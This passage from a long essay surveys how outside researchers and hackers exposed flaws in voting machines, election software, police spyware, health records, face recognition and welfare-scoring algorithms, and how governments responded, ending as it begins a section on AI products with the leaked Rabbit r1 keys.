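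The chess program showed that the device was an ordinary computer that would run any software installed on it. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld also built software, described in *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer*, that falsified results but counted votes correctly when it detected that officials were running a test. Anyone with brief access before an election could install it by changing two chips. One key, which cost less than two euros, fitted all 8,000 machines in the country.

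They found a different flaw in the display, which gave off radio signals. A listener several metres away could tell whether someone was voting for the Christian Democrats, because the party's full name contains an accented letter that changed the signal. The signal from one of the three machines they tested carried 25 metres.

Gonggrijp and Hengeveld acknowledge that the ES3B met every Dutch requirement. The rules specified, for example, how the machine should cope with damp and power cuts, but did not cover attacks. Jacobs and Pieters (2009), in *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*, add that the rules required proof of a failure rate of one in a million for stored votes but did not mention recounts. Only one institute, TNO, had evaluated the machines, and its reports were secret.

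An Irish government commission had already described the attack on the chips in detail in 2004, when Ireland was considering Nedap machines. When members of the Dutch parliament asked about the Irish report, the minister replied that the situation in Ireland was fundamentally different. Ireland's machines at least had paper seals over the electronics, which the Dutch ones lacked.

The campaigners demonstrated their findings on national television on 4 October 2006, seven weeks before a general election. The government had all the machines sealed and replaced their chips with ones that nobody could rewrite. This did little to prevent the attack the campaigners had shown, since an attacker would bring new chips.

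The government also asked its intelligence service to look into the radio signals. The service found that a touchscreen machine from another supplier, Sdu, was much worse than the ES3B, and that someone outside the polling station might reconstruct the whole screen. Three weeks before the election, the minister suspended the Sdu machines' certification, which affected about 10% of voters, including those in Amsterdam. In *Combatting electoral traces*, Pieters calls these signals the crucial issue that led the Netherlands to abandon voting machines.

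The ministry still considered the security of the other machines acceptable. According to Jacobs and Pieters, it argued that under proportional representation a small number of votes has no major influence on the result. That might hold for one altered machine, but it is much less reassuring if somebody could copy altered software onto hundreds of them.

Two independent commissions disagreed with the ministry. According to NDI's *Re-evaluation of the Use of Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*, the first found that officials lacked technical knowledge and had become too dependent on suppliers. This commission also said testers had used outdated standards and the government should have published their reports. The second recommended machines that printed a paper ballot for the voter to check. Engineers built a prototype shielded against radio leaks, but it weighed almost 100 kilograms. In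 May 2008 the government returned to paper.

The hackers' success had causes beyond their technical work. They also threatened legal action, and Jacobs and Pieters partly credit the hackers' frequent and convincing media appearances. Duenas-Cid (2024), in *Trust and distrust in electoral technologies*, stresses that trust in a voting technology also depends on the public administration around it, and the Dutch administration had ignored earlier warnings.

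### The German court

Germany used machines closely related to the ES3B, and the CCC worked with the Dutch campaign on the analysis. In *Beschreibung und Auswertung der Untersuchungen an NEDAP-Wahlcomputern*, their 2007 report for the CCC, Kurz, Rieger and Gonggrijp argue that the Dutch results applied unchanged to the German machines.

The national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), had examined sample machines and recommended approval. Unlike the Dutch rules, the German ones covered tampering, requiring a design in which unauthorised changes to the software would be noticed. If Kurz and colleagues are right that anyone could make such changes undetected, the PTB missed something it was supposed to check. Outsiders couldn't see how the PTB had reached its conclusion. Dieter Richter, a PTB official, explained that test reports weren't written to let outsiders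 judge the quality of a test.

The manufacturer's German distributor, HSG, relied on what it called the "protected environment" around the machines. Its managing director admitted that anyone who took a machine out of that environment could probably manipulate it. The CCC therefore sent observers to elections in several towns. The seals were paper stickers, some of them unsigned, and workers did not check them against a list of serial numbers at any of the polling stations. Observers also found windows open at night in a room where a town stored its machines, and a CCC member was able to stand alone with an unguarded machine before the polls opened.

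About two million Germans voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 parliamentary election. Two voters challenged the use of the machines, first before parliament and then before the constitutional court. Jacobs and Pieters write that the CCC asked the court for a verdict, but the club was not a complainant. It submitted a statement about its tests.

In March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that using the machines had been unconstitutional. It held that elections must be public and that citizens must be able to check the essential steps "reliably and without special expert knowledge". Voters must be able to verify that the machine has recorded their vote correctly, at least as a basis for a later recount. This rules out storing votes only in electronic memory. A message on the screen or a printout of the totals isn't enough, because both come from the machine being checked.

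The court also decided that official testing couldn't replace this check. Locks, seals and criminal penalties weren't enough by themselves either. Even publishing the source code would not help much, because only specialists could evaluate it.

The court's decision rested more on the constitutional principle than on the hackers' evidence. The court summarised the club's tests and the interior ministry's reply that the club gave too much weight to technical security, and it heard two other experts, but it expressly left open whether the machines had broken the technical rules. NDI's *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany* also distinguishes the constitutional argument, which the court accepted, from the claim that hacking had made the results untrustworthy.

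However, the court justified its strict standard partly by the machines' "susceptibility to manipulation". It observed that someone could affect a large number of votes with relatively little effort, whereas fraud with paper ballots takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery. The judges didn't attribute this point to the CCC. The demonstrations presumably made the point harder to dispute, but the court could have reached the same result without knowing about the chess program.

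The court denied the complainants the new election they wanted because it found no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone had manipulated them. It also left parliament free to allow machines that keep a separate record voters can check. According to NDI, Germany has made no move to adopt any.

The Chaos Computer Club (CCC) celebrated the ruling but overstated it in one respect. Its *Federal Constitutional Court Stops Electronic Voting Roulette* (2009) announced that the court had also rejected the secrecy about how the machines worked, but the court left that complaint undecided. The court's standard is uncomfortable for all experts, including hackers, because a voter who has to take the CCC's word is no better off than one who has to trust the PTB. Even with paper ballots, the club still had election software to examine, and in 2017 it turned to PC-Wahl, a program for handling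 election results.

### California hires the critics

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, ordered a review of the state's voting systems and had the University of California run it. Her office's list of reviewers includes several people who had already studied Diebold's machines as outsiders. Dan Wallach had worked on the 2003 study, and Ariel Feldman and J. Alex Halderman had worked on Princeton's.

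This time the state gave its teams machines, source code and the official laboratories' earlier reports, so they didn't have to rely on a leak or a stranger's help. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) summarises their attempts to break into systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. The testers could compromise all three.

The testers had ignored any precautions that counties might take, and critics called the results unrealistic. Matt Blaze, one of the source-code reviewers, replied that the attacks had succeeded because the machines' built-in protections "simply don't work properly" (in a post quoted in Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review*). This is a good answer to the suggestion that the testers had cheated, but it doesn't show whether a county's own locks and procedures would have stopped the attacks. Blaze thought that protecting the systems in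 practice would be very hard, but the teams hadn't tested that.

Bowen withdrew approval of the systems on 3 August 2007 and reapproved them with conditions the same day. Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues (2008), who had tested the Sequoia system, write that their work led to decertification but leave out the reapproval. Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* reports that the optical scanners, which count paper ballots, could stay in use with tighter security and more auditing after elections. Other systems were too flawed for wide use.

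California's review shows that invited testers can find serious flaws too. Its reviewers found many while working under a state contract, though many of them had already shown, through earlier work without a contract, that voting machines had flaws.

### An arrest in India

In 2010 Hari Prasad, an engineer in Hyderabad, obtained an Indian electronic voting machine from an anonymous source. He studied it with colleagues and foreign researchers, including Halderman and Gonggrijp. India's machines were much simpler than Diebold's, and the Election Commission called them tamper-proof. Expert committees had endorsed them without examining the source code, relying largely on what the manufacturers showed them.

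The team showed that someone with physical access could replace a part to make the machine display false totals, or could change the votes stored in its memory. The machine's simple hardware made its software harder to attack but did not protect it against a malicious replacement part.

That August, police arrested Prasad at home and questioned him about who had supplied the machine, which they said was stolen. He spent about a week in custody before a court released him on bail. The authorities had declined to give his team a machine to test on terms it could accept. The case clearly shows the problem with access, since researchers who can't get permission may have to either give up the study or risk being questioned about where they got a machine.

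In 2013 India's Supreme Court called a paper trail indispensable to free and fair elections, in a case brought by the politician Subramanian Swamy. By the 2019 general election, the country's voting machines had printers that briefly showed voters a slip recording their choice.

### From DEF CON to a Georgia courtroom

DEF CON's Voting Village made access to voting machines much easier for a few days a year. It opened in 2017 with more than 25 pieces of election equipment and had over 100 machines by 2019. The organisers reported that visitors found a way into every device that year, but acknowledged that some had repeated already published methods rather than finding new ones.

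The Village is better at showing how little expertise an attack takes than at measuring the risk to an election. Its organisers can display only the machines they manage to buy or borrow, and visitors have only a weekend and no access to the source code. Still, in September of the Village's first year, Virginia withdrew its remaining paperless machines, and officials cited the Las Vegas demonstrations among their reasons.

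In Georgia, voters and a campaign group sued over the state's paperless Diebold machines, the model that Kohno and Feldman had criticised. In 2019, 16 years after the first study, a federal judge, Amy Totenberg, barred the state from using them after that year.

Georgia bought ballot-marking devices from Dominion Voting Systems. The voter makes choices on a screen, and the device prints them on a sheet in words and in a QR code, which a scanner reads to count the vote. The plaintiffs challenged these devices too. With the court's permission, Halderman and Drew Springall of Auburn University spent about twelve weeks testing one.

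Federal and state officials had approved the system. Halderman and Springall found flaws that could let an attacker install malicious software at a single device or from a county's central computer. The software could print a barcode that didn't match the words beside it. The court kept their 2021 report sealed for nearly two years. Meanwhile, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed nine vulnerabilities and recommended precautions, but said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election.

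Dominion commissioned a reply from the research organisation MITRE, which judged the attacks impractical as long as officials strictly controlled access to the equipment. But those controls had already failed once in Georgia. In January 2021, local officials in Coffee County let in people working for allies of Donald Trump, and they copied the voting software. This isn't evidence that they changed any votes.

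Totenberg dismissed the case in 2025 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they hadn't shown the kind of personal injury a federal court requires. The court had given outsiders unusually good access, but it never ruled on whether the state had to act on what they found.

### DVSorder and the slow repair

Most of these studies were about miscounted votes. In 2022 Halderman, Springall and their colleagues described DVSorder, a flaw that changed no votes but threatened the secret ballot. It affected two models of Dominion scanner used in parts of 21 states.

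Many counties publish a record of each ballot so that the public can check the count. The scanners gave each record a supposedly random number to hide the order in which people had voted, but the numbers were predictable, so someone could work out the order. Anyone who knew that a neighbour had been the fortieth person to use a scanner could then look up that neighbour's votes.

The researchers found the flaw using only public records, without borrowing or buying a machine. Federal testers had approved the scanners with the flaw in them. The team told Dominion and the federal authorities before going public in October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections, so counties had a chance to remove the numbers from the data they released.

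The repair was slow, even though this was about as favourable a case for coordinated disclosure as one could ask for. Dominion wrote a fix, and the federal election agency certified the new software in March 2023. Georgia officials decided not to install it until after the 2024 presidential election because they considered updating tens of thousands of devices too large a job. They were weighing a known flaw against the real risk of a botched update, but the delay left Georgia's voters without the patch's protection during that election.

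### Checking the count instead of the machine

Nobody can find every flaw in a voting machine, and repairs may take years to reach polling stations. In 2006, Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of NIST proposed a way around this. They called a voting system software-independent if an undetected software error can't cause an undetectable change in who wins.

A paperless DRE fails this test because its software produces the only record. A scanner that counts hand-marked paper ballots can pass, even though it may be just as badly programmed, because people can compare its totals with the paper. Rivest and Wack also described a stronger version, in which officials can correct the result from the evidence they have, without rerunning the election.

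Paper ballots are useful only if someone checks them. In a risk-limiting audit, a method developed by the statistician Philip Stark, officials examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence stays weak, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong result stand. With a 5% limit, a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count, whatever caused the error.

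The most efficient kind is a ballot-comparison audit, which checks individual paper ballots against the machine's record of each one. Suppose the reported winner leads by 2% of all ballots cast. One misread ballot can shift the margin by at most two votes, which happens when the machine records a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner. The result can therefore be wrong only if the machine misread at least 1% of the ballots.

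If 1% are wrong, the chance that a random ballot looks fine is 99%, and the chance that *n* of them all look fine is 0.99 to the power *n*. This falls below 5% at 299 ballots. Stark's usual method adds a small allowance so that an occasional harmless discrepancy doesn't force a much larger audit. With no discrepancies, the number of ballots is then approximately

*n* = 2 × 1.03905 × ln(1/0.05) / 0.02 = 6.23 / 0.02,

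or 312 after rounding up. The size of the electorate hardly matters, so about 312 ballots would do for a city or for an entire state. The margin matters a lot. At 0.2%, the audit would need over 3,100.

Colorado began statewide audits of this kind in 2017. They have a great advantage over security testing because they work even if nobody has thought of the right attack. Voters can also watch officials draw the ballots and read them out. This comes close to what the German court wanted, although voters would have to trust the formula or learn some statistics.

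Audits depend on the paper being right. A hand-marked ballot records the voter's choice directly, while a ballot-marking device could print the wrong name. In a mock election run by Halderman's group at the University of Michigan, the devices changed one vote on every printed ballot, and only about 7% of unprompted voters reported it. An audit of those ballots would have confirmed the wrong choices. Audits also don't protect ballot secrecy, and the ballot-by-ballot records that make a comparison audit efficient are the sort of data that DVSorder exploited.

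### What a laboratory cannot show

Outsiders found serious flaws in voting machines that official testers had approved, but they may not have been better at testing. Their main contribution was often to get officials to check whether the machines could be attacked. The Dutch rules did not cover attacks, and American standards at the time focused on whether machines worked reliably in normal use. When officials did have security reviewed, as in Ireland in 2004 and California in 2007, their own reviewers found the same kinds of flaws. The Dutch intelligence service found a worse radio leak than the hackers had.

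A laboratory test shows that an attack is possible under test conditions. It can't show how likely anyone is to try the attack, or whether a tired poll worker would notice a broken seal. The CCC's visits to polling stations are valuable for that reason, although they covered only a few towns.

Washington, D.C., ran a more realistic test in 2010, inviting the public to attack a planned internet voting system during a mock election. Testers had to attack the running system from outside, as a real intruder would. Halderman's team took control of it, changed votes and exposed secret ballots. The city dropped its plan to accept ballots over the internet in that November's election.

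None of these studies found evidence that anyone had used the flaws to change a real election. This is more reassuring where there are paper ballots to check. In Georgia in 2020, officials counted about five million paper ballots by hand and confirmed the winner of the presidential race. The lack of evidence means much less for paperless machines, because software like Princeton's would have rewritten the logs, and even innocent handling could destroy what was left. Kurz and colleagues describe how Dortmund lent 290 of its machines for a Dutch election, which meant reprogramming them before they left and again when they returned. That would have erased any trace of tampering in an earlier German election.

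## Does exposure change what governments do? State software and algorithms

After hackers took voting machines apart, the Netherlands and Germany returned to paper ballots. Governments have seldom responded so decisively to flaws in their other software. Some fixed the flaws, some denied them while fixing them, and some carried on as planned, while one German party went to the police.

### Vote-tallying software before an election

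German voters mark paper ballots and poll workers count them by hand, but local election offices use software to pass the results on. One of these programs in 2017 was PC-Wahl. Its maker, vote iT, said it was in use in every German state except the city-states. Outsiders had been trying to examine it for years. Ingo Hoeft, a poll worker, went to court to see the program that Rhineland-Palatinate had used in its 2009 local elections, and lost. One argument against him was that a secure election required secret software.

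On 7 September 2017, 17 days before a parliamentary election, the CCC published *Analyse einer Wahlsoftware*, an analysis of vote-counting software by Schröder, Neumann and Tschirsich. They write that the results had no effective protection against alteration on their way from the municipalities. An attacker could also have sent a doctored update to every office with the program. In Hesse, many municipalities had shared the same login for years, and the public IT provider that ran the program there said it had never looked at the source code. Neumann told DW that the three had done the work in their spare time, in "a couple of evenings" (*Hackers find flaws in vote-counting software*, 2017).

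The analysts didn't claim that anyone could steal the election this way. Poll workers check the official results against their own counts and would probably notice a change. The analysts also hadn't tested whether PC-Wahl added up votes correctly. They feared that false preliminary results on election night, followed by a correction two days later, would damage trust in the vote. The program's developer, Volker Berninger, predicted much the same events but thought they would "have no relevance", because the correct results would still exist on paper, according to AFP's *German hackers say vote software a security 'write-off'* (2017).

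The company told *Der Spiegel* that its software had no weaknesses relevant to security. Neumann pointed out that the company had already begun to fix the weaknesses his team had reported.

Election officials took the report more seriously. Bavaria's returning officer had heard about the problems roughly a week before he issued a press release, *Sicherheit hat bei der Ermittlung der Wahlergebnisse seit jeher Priorität* (2017). He told constituency officials to install the latest updates, and his office's procedure was to confirm each result with its sender through a second channel. In the district of Göppingen, an official letter, *Wahl zum 19. Deutschen Bundestag am 24.09.2017* (2017), told municipalities to phone in their results with the code word "Blaubeerkuchen" (blueberry cake) and then check the figures on the district's website. This check works even if the software is insecure, for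 the same reason that an audit of paper ballots does.

The officials' second channel was useful because the maker's third attempted repair, on 13 September, still had weaknesses, which the CCC described in an updated report five days later. Even so, Thorsten Schröder, one of the three analysts, told The Daily Dot that the software should be safe for the coming election as long as people followed the officials' instructions.

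Nobody acquired a lasting duty to supervise such software. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI (2021), wrote that it had no supervisory role over the federal or state returning officers, though it could help them if they asked. After a software error in the evaluation of Saxony's 2024 state election, a working group of Germany's informatics society called for published source code, independent tests and penalties for violations (datensicherheit.de, *Artikel mit Schlagwort ‘CCC’*). These measures would have met much of Hoeft's request.

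### Police spyware

The CCC's best-known analysis of government software began when someone anonymously sent the club a copy of a program that German police installed on suspects' computers to listen to internet calls. The Federal Constitutional Court had ruled in February 2008 that technical and legal safeguards must confine this kind of wiretap to the suspect's communications.

The Chaos Computer Club (2011) reverse-engineered the program and found that it could do far more. Its operators could install other programs, switch on the computer's microphone or camera, and take screenshots of the browser window, including emails the suspect was still writing. Because the commands were poorly protected, outsiders could also take over an infected computer or plant false evidence on it. The club warned the interior ministry before publishing, to give investigators time to trigger the program's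 self-destruct function.

The authorities and the manufacturer, DigiTask, denied that the program had any illegal functions. They also said the club had examined an outdated version. On 26 October, less than three weeks after its first report, the Chaos Computer Club (2011) published an analysis of a newer version that could still load other programs. Ole Schröder, an interior ministry official, had meanwhile assured parliament that each copy was checked beforehand "so that it can't do more than it is allowed to". The club questioned how anyone could have checked this without the source code.

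Bavaria's interior minister then asked the state's data-protection commissioner, Thomas Petri, to investigate. Petri examined all 23 cases in which Bavarian investigators had used such software between 2008 and 2011, each authorised by a judge. His report, which he summarised in *„Staatstrojaner“-Bericht* (2012), confirmed that the software could have collected data illegally. He found no sign that investigators had used microphones, cameras or keystroke recorders, but in nine cases they had unlawfully read lists of the programs on a suspect's computer. Petri agreed with the CCC that no one could have ruled out hidden functions without the source code.

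His federal counterpart, Peter Schaar, got less far. A parliamentary committee had asked him to examine the program, but the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) didn't have the source code. DigiTask wanted a signed confidentiality clause and €1,200 a day for access, according to The Local's *Data protector 'cannot check police spyware'* (2012). Schaar rejected the terms, and the BKA wouldn't pay.

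The CCC deserves only part of the credit for exposing the program. In January 2011, nine months before the CCC's first report, a court in Landshut ruled against one Bavarian operation that took pictures of a suspect's screen. The CCC turned this local ruling into a national debate and gave other people a copy of the program to examine.

Seven years later Constanze Kurz, a spokeswoman for the club and an avowed opponent of such software, reviewed the developments since then in a talk published as *Virtueller Einbruch*. The authorities had written a standard specification for what the program should do, apparently for the first time, and the BKA had developed its own program. But they also kept buying from companies, and in 2018 they approved a commercial program, FinSpy, for use. The federal data-protection commissioner had no right to see its source code either. A 2017 law had extended police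 use of spyware to dozens of offences, including forgery and drug crimes, although every expert at the parliamentary hearing had criticised it.

In June 2025 the Constitutional Court held that the 2017 law violated the constitution by allowing this wiretapping for several of the listed offences (*Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). Members of the Bundestag pointed out in a written question that the governing coalition still planned to expand police use of spyware. The apparent effect of the CCC's report therefore depends on whether it is judged in 2012, 2017 or 2025. The report led the authorities to write better rules for the software, but not to use it less.

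### Patient records and a fixed launch date

Germany's electronic patient record collects a person's medical documents in one place. In 2025 everyone with statutory health insurance was to get one unless they objected. Gematik, the organisation responsible for the system, had paid for an outside security review, Fraunhofer SIT's *Abschlussbericht Sicherheitsanalyse ePA für alle*.

In December 2024, Bianca Kastl and Martin Tschirsich demonstrated security gaps in the system at the CCC's annual congress. Some had been known for a long time, according to heise online's *38C3*. Kastl and Tschirsich said the gaps would have given access to the files of around 70 million people. Gematik accepted that the attacks were technically possible. The demonstrations don't show that anyone had read a stranger's file.

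The health ministry kept to its plan to begin the rollout on 15 January, according to heise online's *Security flaws in e-patient files*. The government told the Bundestag that it would take measures to block the attacks. Kastl and Tschirsich replied in heise online's *Despite security concerns* that the promised updates would limit the damage from only one of the many attacks they had shown, and that the underlying design was still unsound.

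The record launched nationwide on 29 April 2025. The next day, gematik announced that it had closed another security gap with an "immediate measure". Kastl, Tschirsich and Christoph Saatjohann, a professor of IT security, had found that an electronic substitute for the insurance card let someone look up a patient's address and the date their insurance began, according to heise online's *E-patient file* (2025).

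The ministry had reasons to press ahead. Delay can harm patients whose doctors can't see each other's notes, and the operators did act on the specific attacks the researchers had shown. But Kastl and Tschirsich were mainly criticising how the system establishes a person's identity, and blocking one method of impersonation doesn't fix that. In December 2025 Kastl told the club's next congress that the identity problems persisted and that the system hadn't been secure enough to launch, according to heise online's *39C3*. That month Dahmen, Fischer and colleagues (2025) put questions to the government on behalf of the Green party in *Zum derzeitigen Stand der elektronischen Patientenakte und der digitalen Infrastruktur im Gesundheitswesen*. The researchers had got repairs and plenty of attention, but not the delay or the redesign they thought the system needed.

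### A campaign app and a criminal complaint

CDU Connect belonged to a party rather than the state, but that party led the federal government at the time, and the police took up the case. Campaigners used the app in 2021 to record what voters told them on the doorstep. Lilith Wittmann got into it within a few hours, according to The World's *A massive security flaw exposed in Germany* (2021). She could access personal data on more than 18,000 campaign workers, according to the law firm reuschlaw's *Security vulnerabilities*. She reported the flaw to the party, which took the app offline.

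Coordinated disclosure had worked normally up to this point, but on 3 August Wittmann announced that the Berlin police were investigating her. She collected €2,000 in donations towards a lawyer, the Berliner Zeitung reported. A party spokesperson said that the party's police complaint had not been directed at her, according to PortSwigger's *Christian Democratic Union spokesperson says police report was not directed at security*. This may be true, since an organisation can have good reason to call the police about a data leak, but the police had still named Wittmann as a suspect.

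The party backed down after an outcry on social media, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Wittmann was fairly well known and had the CCC's support. A student who reported a flaw in a small town's website might not attract an outcry.

### Face recognition in a station and in a police database

From August 2017 to July 2018, Germany's Federal Police tested automatic face recognition on volunteers at Berlin's Südkreuz station. The CCC criticised the trial from its published results, without needing the software, and called the results unconvincing and deliberately prettified. Left party members of parliament quoted this criticism in their questions to the government, printed in *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018). In December 2017, the news site netzpolitik.org had already complained of high error rates.

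The acceptable error rate depends on how many innocent people walk past the cameras. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 passengers use a station in a day, the police are looking for 10 of them, and the system recognises 80% of wanted people. It will correctly flag 8. The number of false alarms is the number of innocent passengers, 99,990, multiplied by the share that the system mistakes for somebody on the list.

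| Innocent passengers wrongly matched | False alarms a day | Correct alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 8 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 44% |

Even if a system is right about 999 in every 1,000 innocent passengers, about 93% of its alarms would therefore be false. Officers would stop about 100 innocent people a day at a single station, or learn to ignore the alarms. If the police were looking for only one passenger, rather than 10, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. This base-rate problem affects every search for something rare.

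One remedy is to raise the alarm only when two different systems both report a match. If each wrongly matches one innocent passenger in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same person only once in a million, or about once every ten days at this station. But the mistakes probably won't be independent, because both systems are likely to wrongly match a man who looks like a wanted man. The police would also miss more of the people they want. If each system recognises 80% of those people, both would recognise only 64% of them, again assuming independence.

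An alliance of opponents argued in *Zum Abschlussbericht Südkreuz* (2018) that the face recognition trial had been illegal from the start and that the people running it had always wanted a favourable result. The alliance expected the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, to introduce the technology widely, but in January 2020 he removed it from a draft police law. The Federal Police (Bundespolizei 2021) later wrote that the equipment was gone and that they were using no face recognition of this kind. The critics got what they wanted, though legal doubts and coalition politics may have mattered more to Seehofer than their calculations.

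Other authorities meanwhile used face recognition with less publicity. In spring 2024, journalists revealed that Berlin prosecutors had used it in several investigations, and the city's data-protection commissioner then reviewed the practice, according to her office's *Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte stellt Jahresbericht 2024 vor* (2025).

In a 2025 lawsuit supported by the CCC, IT security professional Janik Besendorf challenges how the BKA tested facial recognition. He alleges that the BKA illegally gave a Fraunhofer research institute nearly five million face images from a central police database, including his own, to test four recognition systems, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges German police misusing facial recognition images for system tests*. Better official tests are hard to run without inviting this objection, because a trial with a few hundred volunteers reveals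 little about rare mistakes, and one with millions of real faces uses people who never agreed to take part.

Besendorf could not test the systems himself, and even test results are hard to get. A letter from the Bundeskriminalamt (2021) shows that the BKA released a comparison of face-recognition products without saying which maker's product had achieved which result, so an applicant had to write again to ask for the names. Members of parliament have only somewhat better access. The government classified large parts of one answer about the BKA's surveillance tools, according to the questions that prompted a later reply from the Bundesregierung (federal government).

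A legal challenge can get around some of this secrecy. In Britain, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal campaign group Foxglove challenged a Home Office program that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. The Home Office dropped the program in August 2020, before a judge had ruled on the case. The two groups had never run the program, but knowing that it used nationality was enough to bring a case.

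### Scoring people on welfare

Journalists have come closest to giving a government algorithm the kind of examination that hackers gave voting machines. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, spent two years looking for a welfare system whose training data, model file and code it could obtain. Lighthouse Reports (2023) says it made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries and chose Rotterdam largely because the city was unusually open. The city also sent the reporters some of the key information by accident, according to *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023).

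Rotterdam's model, built by the consultancy Accenture, gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score, which officials used in deciding whom to investigate. Because the reporters had the model itself, they could enter an invented person, change only one characteristic, such as sex or knowledge of Dutch, and see how much the score changed. They found that the model systematically gave higher risk scores to vulnerable groups, including people from ethnic minorities.

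Some people with high scores only had to send in documents, while others had investigators in their homes, who reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to work out who lived there. Lighthouse Reports found that small errors led to reduced or lost benefits, or to large repayment demands. The algorithm scored tens of thousands of people, but a score could only start an investigation, so Feathers overstates the case in writing that the city used the algorithm to deny benefits to that many people.

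Accounts differ on why Rotterdam stopped using the algorithm. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city discontinued it in 2023, after the journalists had exposed its biases. But an article from the investigation, on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, says that Rotterdam had paused the model in 2021. Government-backed auditors had found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data might bias the results. The earlier date is more convincing, since the journalists had reason to claim credit and didn't. Their work may have made it harder for the city to bring the model back. It also went beyond the auditors' findings, since Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

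Amsterdam did run such tests. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* examines a model that the city designed to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, so the developers adjusted the training data. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. Amsterdam gave up the project. The journalists published their analysis afterwards, so the success was the city's, which checked its own work and then let outsiders see it.

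In France the family-benefits agency, CNAF, also gives recipients a risk score. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net asked for the source code and obtained two older versions, but the agency withheld the one in use, saying its release would help people cheat. The older versions showed that a low income, unemployment or an address in a poor district raised a person's score. The agency defended the model by saying it looked for payment errors, which are more likely in complicated cases. It also confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias.

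The agency could be right that people with irregular incomes have more errors in their files. That would explain their higher scores, but the scores could still do harm, because families that have done nothing wrong also go through inspections. An outsider would need the results of past inspections as well as the code to find out whether the model wrongly flags poor families more often than others with equally accurate files. In October 2024 La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations took the matter to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

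Van Schie and colleagues think Rotterdam could have found the model's biases before using it, by examining its categories and the history of Dutch welfare behind them. If so, a public list of variables would spare outsiders many of those 100 requests. But it wouldn't replace the experiment, because nobody could have learned from a list that Amsterdam's correction would overshoot.

### What the successful cases have in common

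Most of the authorities that changed course were under pressure from someone other than the tester. Courts put pressure on the German police and the British Home Office. After the spyware report, members of parliament asked questions and a state minister ordered an inspection. In Rotterdam, official auditors had already raised doubts. The testers also worked with news organisations that could keep covering a story for more than a day. *Die Zeit* published the PC-Wahl findings, and Lighthouse Reports investigated Rotterdam with the magazine *WIRED*.

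A deadline can help or hinder repairs. Officials couldn't postpone the 2017 election, so they had to make the count safe in 17 days. The health ministry could have postponed the patient record, but it had committed to a date, and the researchers who found gaps in the system became an obstacle to meeting it. Publicity also seems to be much better at getting small repairs than large ones. A telephone call and a code word cost almost nothing, whereas changing how a health system identifies 70 million people is expensive and slow.

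These patterns come from a handful of remembered cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often exposure works. Suppose the public knows of ten disclosures and the authority made a real change after six of them, an apparent success rate of 60%. Suppose testers also reported another 40 flaws that never reached the news. If the authorities ignored all 40, the true rate is 6 in 50, or 12%. If the 40 stayed out of the news because the authorities quietly fixed them, the true rate is 46 in 50, or 92%.

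Even a complete list would not show whether exposure caused the changes. Rotterdam had stopped using its model before the journalists published, and Seehofer might have dropped face recognition even if the CCC had said nothing. A fairer test would compare similar flaws that testers reported to similar offices, some with publicity and some without. Organisations that help people report flaws, such as the CCC, could supply some of the data by recording every report they pass on and what the recipient did about it, including repairs that were never made public.

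## What can outsiders learn about AI products, and what stays hidden?

The reporters who examined Rotterdam's welfare algorithm could experiment on it because the city had given them the model. Some AI developers also publish their models for anyone to download, but the makers of the best-known chatbots don't. Outsiders testing these chatbots usually have only an ordinary user account and whatever the company has left visible on the internet.

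Outsiders have found two kinds of flaw in AI products. Software faults are mistakes in the conventional programs around a model, such as a database without a password. An engineer can often fix one in an afternoon and confirm that it is gone. Behavioural faults are in the model's own output, such as false, biased or dangerous answers. They may appear only some of the time, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a bad one the next. The company can usually make bad answers rarer, but it may never eliminate them, and they can return with the next version.

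### Open databases and old passwords

The Rabbit r1 is a pocket-sized AI assistant that went on sale in 2024. A group called Rabbitude took its software apart to explain how it worked and to add features. On 16 May that year, its members got access to the source code and found several keys in it, which work like passwords between programs. Rabbitude said anyone with the keys could read every answer an r1 had ever given, change its replies or disable the devices, according to Android Authority's *Thought the Rabbit R1 saga couldn't get worse?* (2024). To prove they had access, members emailed reporters at 404 Media from Rabbit's internal addresses.

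Rabbit revoked the keys on 26 June, a day after Rabbitude went public. The group claimed that the company had known about the leak and ignored it. Rabbit replied, in *penetration test results and security measures to protect data security*, that an employee had leaked the keys and that this was not a breach of its security systems. 404 Media's *Rabbit Says Breach 'Not Caused by a Breach'* pointed out that insider leaks are a common way for companies to get hacked. Even if an employee did leak the keys, that doesn't explain why the keys were in the code.

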